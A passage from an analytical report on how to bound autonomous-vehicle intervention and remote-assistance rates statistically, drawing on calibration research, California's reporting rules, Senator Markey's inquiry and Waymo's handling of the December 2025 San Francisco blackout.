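Estimating that intervention rate to within 20% takes 96 interventions, or about 16 days of driving. A company can therefore establish its intervention rate long before its fatality rate. Establishing a limit becomes harder as the cars improve. The same fleet would have to drive for 50 days without an intervention to establish a limit of one per million miles. Even for the easier target, 12 hours of driving covers only one day's weather and the roads the cars happened to use.

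### Adding what engineers already know

Before a car drives its first test mile, its engineers already have some evidence from design reviews, simulation and closed tracks. Bayesian inference combines their confidence from this evidence with the driving record. It usually requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify all of those numbers.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only one or two facts about the prior, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic distribution that fits them.

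They cite an example in which this method reduces the 275 million miles to 69 million. The assessor has to be 90% confident beforehand that the car's fatality rate is at least 100 times lower than the target. Call the target $p$ and the lower rate $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the car is exactly at $\varepsilon$ with probability 0.9 and just above $p$ with probability 0.1. After $n$ clean miles, the probability that it meets the target is

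$$\frac{0.9\,e^{-\varepsilon n}}{0.9\,e^{-\varepsilon n}+0.1\,e^{-pn}},$$

which reaches 95% at about 69 million miles.

The same formula works for interventions. If the target is one per 10,000 miles and the assessor starts out 90% confident that the rate is at most one per million, about 7,500 miles without an intervention, instead of 30,000, are enough to give a 95% probability that this particular car meets its target. If the assessor starts out only 50% confident, it takes 29,700 miles, which is almost no saving. The 95% figure is therefore only as trustworthy as the assessor's starting confidence.

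Bishop and colleagues mainly address the more modest question of how much further a fleet can drive before the risk of a mishap becomes unacceptable, a distance they call the confidence horizon. Suppose the assessor is 92% confident that the design has no fault that could cause a mishap. After 100,000 miles without a mishap, the operator can be 95% confident of another 500,000 mishap-free miles. Most of that confidence was there before any driving, because the assessor was already at least 92% confident that the fleet could drive any distance without a mishap.

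With a starting confidence of 50%, the same record supports only another 20,000 miles at 95% confidence. The operator can drive those miles, add them to the record and calculate a new horizon. Doubling the record in one step would lower the confidence to 83%, which gives a company a numerical reason to expand gradually.

A growing fleet reaches the horizon sooner. If the horizon is five times the distance already driven, a fleet of constant size that has operated for one year will take five more years to reach it. If new cars join at a steady rate, the fleet will take only about 1.45 more years. In another of Bishop and colleagues' examples, doubling production after five years cuts the remaining time from 7.2 years to 5.8.

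A single mishap removes all confidence, because the argument depends on the chance that the car has no relevant fault. The worst-case version of the intervention example has the same weakness, because an assessor who says only that the rate is "at most one per million miles" allows for a rate of exactly zero, which one intervention rules out. The method therefore suits events that should never happen, such as a missed conflict at a merge. The Poisson limit is more useful for ordinary interventions, which even a good car will have.

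### California's disengagement reports

California's old disengagement reports don't meet the requirements of the Poisson formula because they had neither a consistent definition of an intervention nor a constant rate.

The count depended on when each company told its safety drivers to take over. Suppose drivers take over 50 times in 100,000 miles and the company concludes that only five were necessary. The 95% upper limit is 63 per 100,000 miles for all takeovers and 10.5 for the necessary ones. Each limit is correct for the takeovers it covers, and an operator planning a remote team might need either.

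When a driver takes over early, it is also impossible to observe what the car would have done. According to Kalra and Paddock, developers analyse such incidents afterwards to work out whether the car would have crashed. A count of necessary takeovers therefore depends on these reconstructions as well as the driving record, and the 5% does not include errors in them.

The mix of roads matters just as much. If a car needs a human once per 100,000 miles on highways and 25 times per 100,000 miles in cities, a company that does 90% of its testing on highways will average 3.4 interventions per 100,000 miles. If its customers drive half their miles in cities, they will average 13. Calculating a separate limit for each type of road fixes this, but each limit is based on fewer miles.

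Software updates have a similar effect. Suppose the old version drove 90,000 of the 100,000 miles and had all five interventions, and the new version has driven 10,000 miles without any. The combined record gives a limit of 10.5 interventions per 100,000 miles, while the new version's record alone gives a limit of 30. The company can justify the lower limit if it can show that the update made nothing worse, and Bishop and colleagues point to research on how to make that argument formally. If engineers merely expect an improvement, the company should use 30.

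The rules that replaced these reports in April 2026 are the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless testing in 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies must now report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, as well as more about collisions, California DMV announced. Inside Global Tech notes in a legal summary that the duties depend on the type of permit and whether the car needs a driver. Some provisions take effect later than others.

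Immobilisation reports apply only to driverless cars. In its rules on immobilisation, California DMV defines manual intervention as a person driving the stranded car or, if the car has no manual controls, a remote driver supporting it. The department does not name requests for remote advice among the measures in its announcement.

The new data should allow a better estimate of how often the technology fails, but they won't measure the total need for human intervention. A test driver's takeover now counts only if it responds to a malfunction or degradation, so the data can omit necessary takeovers when a cautious driver acts before the malfunction becomes visible.

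The state also requires 50,000 miles in each phase of testing for light-duty vehicles. Even if a car completed those miles without a system failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be 6 per 100,000 miles, or about one every 17,000 miles. That limit is useful for planning a support team, but 50,000 miles without a death can rule out only death rates more than about 5,500 times that of human drivers.

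### Calibrating when a robot asks for help

A developer can control the number of requests directly by adjusting how uncertain the software must be before it asks for help. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) does this with a guarantee on both errors and requests.

In one of their simulations, two cars start at opposite ends of a room and have to swap places through five hallways, each only one car wide. A simulated human drives one car and picks a hallway without announcing it. The robot car's software gives each hallway a confidence score, keeps those above a threshold, and plans the best action for each one it kept. If the best action is the same for all of them, the car takes it. If the actions differ, the car asks the human which hallway they chose. If no hallway scores above the threshold, the car stops and fails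 the task.

Suppose the scores are 0.70, 0.20, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and each hallway requires a different action. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first hallway remains, so the car proceeds. With a threshold of 0.15, two remain, so it asks for help. Lowering the threshold leads to more requests and fewer wrong actions.

To choose the threshold, the developer sets limits on the error rate and the help rate, and a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails. The developer then collects calibration cases in which the human's true intention is known. For each possible threshold, a program calculates how often the best action was missing from the car's options and how often the car would have asked for help.

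A setting passes only if the data are enough to reject the hypothesis that either true rate is above its limit. For each rate, Lidard and colleagues calculate a p-value, an upper bound on the chance of a result this good if the true rate were at the limit. They use the larger of the two p-values, so one good rate can't make up for a bad one.

Combining 2,000 thresholds with five values of another setting, which controls how sharply the scores differ, gives 10,000 combinations to test. If all were bad and each faced a test with a 1% error rate, about 100 could pass by luck. Dividing the 1% among the 10,000 tests would prevent this but make each test extremely strict.

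Fixed-sequence testing is less wasteful. The developer chooses several starting points and an order of testing before looking at the data, and divides $\delta$ among the starting points. From each one, testing continues until a setting fails. A bad setting can be approved only if the first bad one in some sequence passes by chance, which has a total probability of at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration cases, every approved setting keeps both rates within their limits.

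### What the experiments found

Lidard and colleagues used 400 calibration cases and a $\delta$ of 1%. They limited errors to 15% in the two navigation tasks and 25% in the two sorting tasks, which used real robot arms. They mainly compared their method with KnowNo, an earlier method that limits errors but not requests for help. Each cell gives the share of tasks planned successfully, followed by the share in which the robot asked for help.

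| Task | Calibrated for both rates | KnowNo | Never asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallways | 86%, 27% | 87%, 58% | 59%, 0% |
| Moving around a house with a person | 86%, 0% | 88%, 58% | 61%, 0% |
| Sorting objects | 76%, 87% | 75%, 98% | 58%, 0% |
| Sorting with two arms | 75%, 85% | 75%, 93% | 40%, 0% |

The hallway result is the most encouraging for driving, because the car asked for help less than half as often and succeeded nearly as often. A better prediction model also cut the help rate from 27% to 4% at about the same success rate.

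The household result of 86% is hard to explain, because a robot that never asks for help should simply take its most confident action, and the robot that always did so succeeded only 61% of the time. The overall saving is also unclear, since the paper's introduction gives it as 5–30% and its conclusion as 8–87%.

Errors in these tasks are also far less serious than errors in a highway merge. An error limit of 15% may be acceptable if an error means that a simulated robot picks the wrong hallway, but no operator could accept it in fast traffic. To show an error rate below one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, a developer would need about 3,000 calibration cases without an error.

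### The cost of a small calibration set

For a single setting chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple limit. With $M$ independent cases and an observed rate $\hat r$, the true rate is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2M}}.$$

With 1,000 cases and a $\delta$ of 5%, the second term is 0.039. If the car asked for help in 20% of the cases, the limit is 23.9%.

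In the earlier example of 3,000 merges an hour and 30-second tasks, a help rate of 20% produces 600 calls an hour and requires 14 supervisors for 99.9% reliability. A rate of 23.9% produces 717 calls and requires 15. Allowing for statistical uncertainty therefore adds only one supervisor. The calculation still assumes that calls arrive independently.

Hoeffding's inequality is simple but gives loose limits for rare events. If the car requests help in 50 of 1,000 cases, the inequality gives an upper limit of 8.9%, while an exact calculation gives about 6.3%. With no requests, the limits are 3.9% and 0.3%. Lidard and colleagues therefore use a tighter inequality, Hoeffding-Bentkus.

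In the hallway task, Lidard and colleagues found that fewer settings passed as they tightened the limits on errors and requests together, until none did. When no setting passes, the developer has no certificate, and the car shouldn't operate under those limits. A setting may still meet the limits but have been tested on too few cases to show it. For example, if the help limit is 20% and the observed rate is 17%, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 20.9% with 1,000 cases, which fails, but 19.7% with 2,000 cases, which passes. When more data don't help, the developer has to improve the predictor or accept more errors or requests.

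### Tasks with several decisions

When a car makes several decisions in a row, a wrong action may lead it into situations that the calibration cases never included. Lidard and colleagues handle this by treating the whole sequence of decisions as one case and adding the error limit to the help limit. If both limits are 15%, the help rate for the sequence is guaranteed to be at most 30%. To promise at most 20% with an error limit of 15%, a developer has to calibrate the help rate to 5%.

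The guarantee also assumes that the human gives a correct answer and that the car carries out the chosen action properly. In the two-arm task, the robot planned correctly 75% of the time but completed 67% of the 30 tasks used to check execution. Lidard and colleagues call such control failures the main limitation of their method.

### An average guarantee and a guarantee for the data in hand

Conformal prediction can calibrate a warning system with far fewer cases, but its usual guarantee is weaker. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses it to alert drivers to danger. The software predicts how close other road users will come, turns this into a safety score, and ranks that score among those from past situations that proved dangerous. It alerts the driver unless the score is higher than nearly all of them.

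The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that a new dangerous situation is equally likely to take any place when ranked by safety with past ones. With 30 past cases, the new one has a 1/31 chance, or 3.2%, of ranking as the safest. A system that issues an alert unless the new situation ranks as the safest will miss 3.2% of dangerous situations on average. On two sets of real driving data, the share of dangerous situations missed stayed below the guaranteed limit, and in many set-ups fewer than 1% of safe situations triggered an alert.

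But the 3.2% is an average over all the sets of 30 cases that the developer might have collected, and a developer has only one set. If its cases happen to be unusually easy to recognise as dangerous, the system will stay silent too often. The probability that the system's true miss rate exceeds 5% is $0.95^{30}$, or 21%.

*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) also shows, in a simple simulation, that conformal predictors can meet a 5% limit on average while many individual predictors exceed it. The paper's own method, like Lidard and colleagues', gives a limit that holds with high probability for the training data actually used. For a drone avoiding obstacles, the method used 20,000 simulated training environments to guarantee that at most 12.8% of predictions would be wrong, and the measured rate in simulation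 was 10.1%.

The stronger guarantee matters more for a fleet than for a single driver. Luo and colleagues argue that a guarantee that holds on average is enough for most drivers, because they so rarely face a collision, but accept that it may reassure a fleet operator less. If an operator installs the same badly calibrated threshold in 1,000 cars, all of them will miss too many dangers, and the errors won't average out.

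The stronger guarantee doesn't have to require much more data. Luo and colleagues estimate how many dangerous cases it needs with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 600 for a 5% limit at 95% confidence, even if the system misses none of them. An exact calculation requires only 59, about twice as many as the conformal method, provided that the developer fixes the threshold beforehand.

Neither figure limits how often the system gives an alert. Luo and colleagues guarantee a limit on the share of dangers missed, but only measure the false alarm rate. They also prove that with too few dangerous cases, any system that uses only the ranking must give alerts almost constantly. With ten dangerous cases and a guaranteed miss rate of at most 1%, at least 89% of safe situations would cause an alert, so an operator that called a supervisor for each alert would save almost nothing.

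### A different city, season or software version

Both approaches assume that future driving will resemble the driving in the data. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer record to predict winter, and note that a single test car can't sample all the regions where a fleet will operate. Collecting more summer miles tightens the limit only for summer driving.

If conditions change for only some merges, the highest possible help rate can be calculated. Suppose the certified limit is 20%, and 10% of future merges occur in conditions absent from the calibration cases. If the car asks for help in all of those, the overall rate is at most $0.9 \times 20\% + 10\% = 28\%$. The same calculation raises an error limit of 5% to 14.5%. An intervention rate per mile has no such maximum, because a car can need help several times in one mile.

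However, the 10% needs a justification, and the worst changes affect nearly all cars at once. A help rate calibrated on ordinary days would have been little use for staffing during the San Francisco blackout.

Operators can watch for changes in the intervention rate, but it takes many miles to detect them. Suppose the usual rate is 5 interventions per 100,000 miles, and the operator investigates whenever there are 10 or more in that distance. This causes a false alarm about 3% of the time. If the true rate doubles to 10, the operator has only a 54% chance of noticing within the next 100,000 miles.

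Recalibration may be quicker than collecting a new driving record. Luo and colleagues argue that their method can adapt easily to new conditions because most of their experiments used only about 50 dangerous cases. But if one merge in 1,000 is dangerous, the operator needs about 50,000 merges in the new city to collect that many.

A software update is easier to handle by calibration than by counting miles. For a single decision, the developer can run the new predictor on the old recorded cases, because the human's true intention in each case hasn't changed. The developer can't reuse logged miles this way, because a car that drives differently changes what happens around it. Reusing the recorded cases works only if the developer didn't use them to improve the new software. Otherwise the software would perform better on them than on new cases, and the calculated limit would be too low.

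## What robotaxi companies disclose about remote help

Robotaxi companies already hold the records needed to calculate upper bounds on intervention rates. In its letter to the US Senate, Waymo writes that it tracks requests for remote assistance by city, time of day and miles driven so that it has enough staff. Outsiders have only what the companies publish. They would like to know how often cars request advice, because staff at these companies seldom or never take control.

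### Seven companies, no rate

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. One question asked how many remote assistance sessions occur per mile or per trip, and what share of them change the car's driving plan. All seven companies had replied by the end of March. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Markey's office, states that none gave a rate.

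Aurora wrote only that the frequency of remote help varies. May Mobility argued that its rate keeps changing as the technology improves, and that companies measure it differently, so the numbers could be misleading. Nuro cited security, privacy and proprietary information. Tesla skipped the question and mentioned trade secrets at the end of its letter. Waymo said that competitors could use the rate to judge its engineering progress. It also said that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

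Motional and Zoox explained when their cars request help but not how often. Motional said that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. That share could fall even while the total number of requests rises.

May Mobility's objection is the most convincing, but it supports standardising the definition rather than withholding the number. Trade secrecy is a plausible reason to withhold an exact rate, but a weaker one to withhold an upper limit. A company could state with 95% confidence that its staff answer at most one request per 10 miles, and competitors would learn little else. An outside auditor could check the limit against the company's logs. Waymo has let the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance programme, although that audit covered training and working practices.

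Markey's office argues that frequent human help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, and that the public deserves to know how often it happens. In a letter asking the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate, Markey (2026) concedes that remote assistance is not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup. The rate alone wouldn't determine how autonomous a car is, but it would help show how many people a fleet needs.

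### When advice amounts to driving

Tesla's remote staff have the most control over the car. They can move it a short distance forwards or backwards, change its path and, as a last resort, drive it slowly. The other six companies say their remote staff don't drive. Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving, which lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. Waymo says nobody has used it outside training.

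Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a remote adviser can still be doing part of the driving, for example by telling the car what colour a traffic light is. Waymo describes such advice as just one additional input, but Koopman points out that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer. He suggests that while a Waymo car is asking for help, it could count as a Level 2 system, which a human driver has to supervise.

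The companies reply that their cars check the advice and reject anything unsafe. Markey's office disputes this, citing a National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent when it passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. This case shows that the car's own check can fail, though not how often. A car can probably check whether a suggested path is clear more easily than it can check whether a human has understood the scene correctly.

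Koopman's argument matters more for safety than for staffing, because an agent is busy for the same amount of time whether the work counts as advice or driving. If wrong advice can cause a dangerous manoeuvre, the operator needs a limit on the agents' error rate as well as on waiting times.

### Cruise's figures from 2023

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, disclosed more in 2023, after The New York Times reported that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles (quoted in DSHR's Blog, 2023). Teslarati reports that Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied that this figure counted every session a car started, including many that the car resolved before a human looked. Gizmodo reports that Cruise gave a typical rate of one session every four to five miles, and that Vogt said cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time. Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles,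 according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*.

An outsider can use these figures to estimate how busy the staff were and how long a session lasted. An assistant with 15 cars that each need help 2% of the time is busy 30% of the time. With 20 cars that each need help 4% of the time, the assistant is busy 80% of the time. At an assumed average speed of 15 miles per hour, a car takes 16 to 20 minutes to cover four to five miles, so a session would last about 19 to 48 seconds, which is 2–4% of that time.

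These are rough estimates for software that is now three years old, and they don't show how often Waymo's cars request help in 2026. They do suggest that 30 seconds is a reasonable session length to try.

### What 70 agents can handle

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time. The fleet had 3,000 vehicles and drove more than four million miles a week. Of the seven companies, only Waymo told Markey how many agents it has on duty, so an outsider can't do the following calculation for the others from their letters.

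Seventy agents working around the clock supply 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week. Spread over four million miles, that is 10.6 seconds of human time per mile. If $N$ agents are on duty, sessions last $s$ seconds on average, and the fleet drives $M$ miles a week, the number of sessions per mile is at most

$$r_{max} = \frac{N \times 168 \times 3600}{s\,M}.$$

For 30-second sessions, the ceiling is 0.35 per mile, or one session every 2.8 miles.

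| Average session | Most sessions a week | Most sessions per mile | Shortest average distance between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4.2 million | 1.06 | 0.9 miles |
| 30 seconds | 1.4 million | 0.35 | 2.8 miles |
| 1 minute | 710,000 | 0.18 | 5.7 miles |
| 2 minutes | 350,000 | 0.09 | 11 miles |
| 10 minutes | 71,000 | 0.02 | 57 miles |

Waymo writes that an interaction typically lasts only seconds, so the top rows are probably the relevant ones. At 30 seconds a session, Waymo's staff could handle even one session every four to five miles, the rate Cruise reported in 2023, so these rows rule out very little. Waymo's cars may well need much less help than Cruise's did, but the staffing figures don't show it.

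The true rate could be far below the ceiling, which assumes that agents are never idle. A company needs spare staff to answer calls quickly. In the earlier loss-formula example, a team of 71 could answer 99.9% of calls immediately only if no more than about 50 of them were busy on average. If Waymo's agents worked to that standard as a single team, the ceiling for 30-second sessions would fall to about one session every four miles. Some agents also respond to collisions, talk to police and arrange towing, which leaves less time for advice.

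The ceiling applies only to sessions that occupy a human. The cars could send more requests than that, because a request that the car resolves by itself may take no agent time. To calculate the actual rate, an outsider would need Waymo to disclose the average session length and the share of time that agents spend on sessions. Waymo already measures handling time to assess its agents.

A weekly average also doesn't show how busy the busiest hour is. Waymo's agents return to a general pool after each request, which uses their time well when cities are busy at different times. But each agent can answer only the types of request they are certified for, so only some agents may be able to help during a surge of one type.

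### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) writes that its cars detected dark traffic signals from about noon and had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for remote agents to confirm that it was safe to cross began to rise far above the usual number. A car that has sent a request waits until an agent answers, so some cars stood at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

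Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, totaling at least 53 hours. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the vehicle in the rest. SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figure counts stops, and some cars must have stopped more than once. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic or congestion from the outage.

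Waymo doesn't say how long its cars waited for an answer, only that the waits were longer than usual. A rough calculation shows how a backlog could form. If an agent had spent 30 seconds confirming each of the roughly 7,000 dark-signal crossings that Waymo reported, the work would have taken 58 hours. That would have kept about five agents busy if the requests had been spread evenly from noon to 11 p.m., but handling them all within one hour would have taken 58 agents, nearly as many as Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later.

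The real number of requests was probably lower, since the cars ask only occasionally. But waiting cars blocked others, so the requests were not independent. An outsider can't work out how long the queue was without knowing the number of requests per minute and the number of agents certified to answer them.

The city's emergency dispatchers had to wait as well. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., spending 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41 minutes. In an earlier incident in June 2025, San Francisco dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

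A calculation based only on the agents who advise cars would miss the hotline staff and the people who retrieve vehicles. Both groups can also be understaffed in an emergency, and they are harder than the agents to replace with better software.

Waymo stopped offering rides, but this didn't clear the streets at once. The city received most reports of trouble afterward, between 6 and 8 p.m. Zoox told Markey that it makes fewer robotaxis available when its remote staff are too busy. This is a sensible way to keep demand within what a team can handle, but it works slowly in a sudden outage because the cars already on the road still need help.

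Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark a region as having a blackout. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told city supervisors that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

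This change should prevent the same backlog, probably more effectively than hiring more agents would. But it reduces requests by removing a human check that Waymo had introduced as a precaution. Judging whether the change is safe requires knowing how often agents had told a car not to cross. The change also would not reduce requests during an earthquake or a flood, when cars would need help with different problems.

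At the hearing on 2 March, Waymo apologised and described better training for hotline staff and a system for prioritising problems. SFCTA reports that the company declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond. It also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to vehicles, although two weeks earlier it had published worldwide figures for both.

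### Rules on staffing and reporting

A government could require a fixed number of remote staff per vehicle. China's earlier ratio of about one operator to three vehicles would require 1,000 people on duty for a fleet of 3,000, about 14 times as many as Waymo had in February. Such a rule is easy to check, but it requires the same number of staff whether cars request help every mile or once a week, so companies could not reduce staffing by improving their software.

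Another option is to limit the waiting time and let the company work out how many people it needs. The Voice of San Francisco quotes Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who contrasted the 30 seconds he said the law requires with the 50 minutes dispatchers had described. This limit is more useful than a ratio if it also applies during emergencies, because the average number of staff is least informative then.

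California's closest equivalent to a public count of remote interventions is the "stoppage event", which the Public Utilities Commission defines as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car can't proceed without outside help. If agents usually answer within seconds, the count misses nearly all their work. Waymo objects that the count can also be too high, because nobody can be certain without an expert review that the car needed the help.

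Companies report stoppages to the commission, but the public may not see the numbers. On 9 January, Waymo refused to say how many cars had stalled in the outage, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number three weeks later but still claims that its quarterly data is confidential. San Francisco wants the number, duration and location of stoppages made public so it can plan for emergencies. The state's April reporting measures don't mention requests for remote advice.

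Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. In a press release of 31 March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced a forthcoming bill that would set standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff and for communication delay. It would also require companies to report on their operations. If the bill required only the two figures that Markey first requested, sessions per mile and the share of sessions that change the car's plan, the public could compare companies but couldn't tell whether a company's remote team was large enough. To judge that, the public would also need to know how long agents spend on each session and how many requests arrive in the busiest hour.
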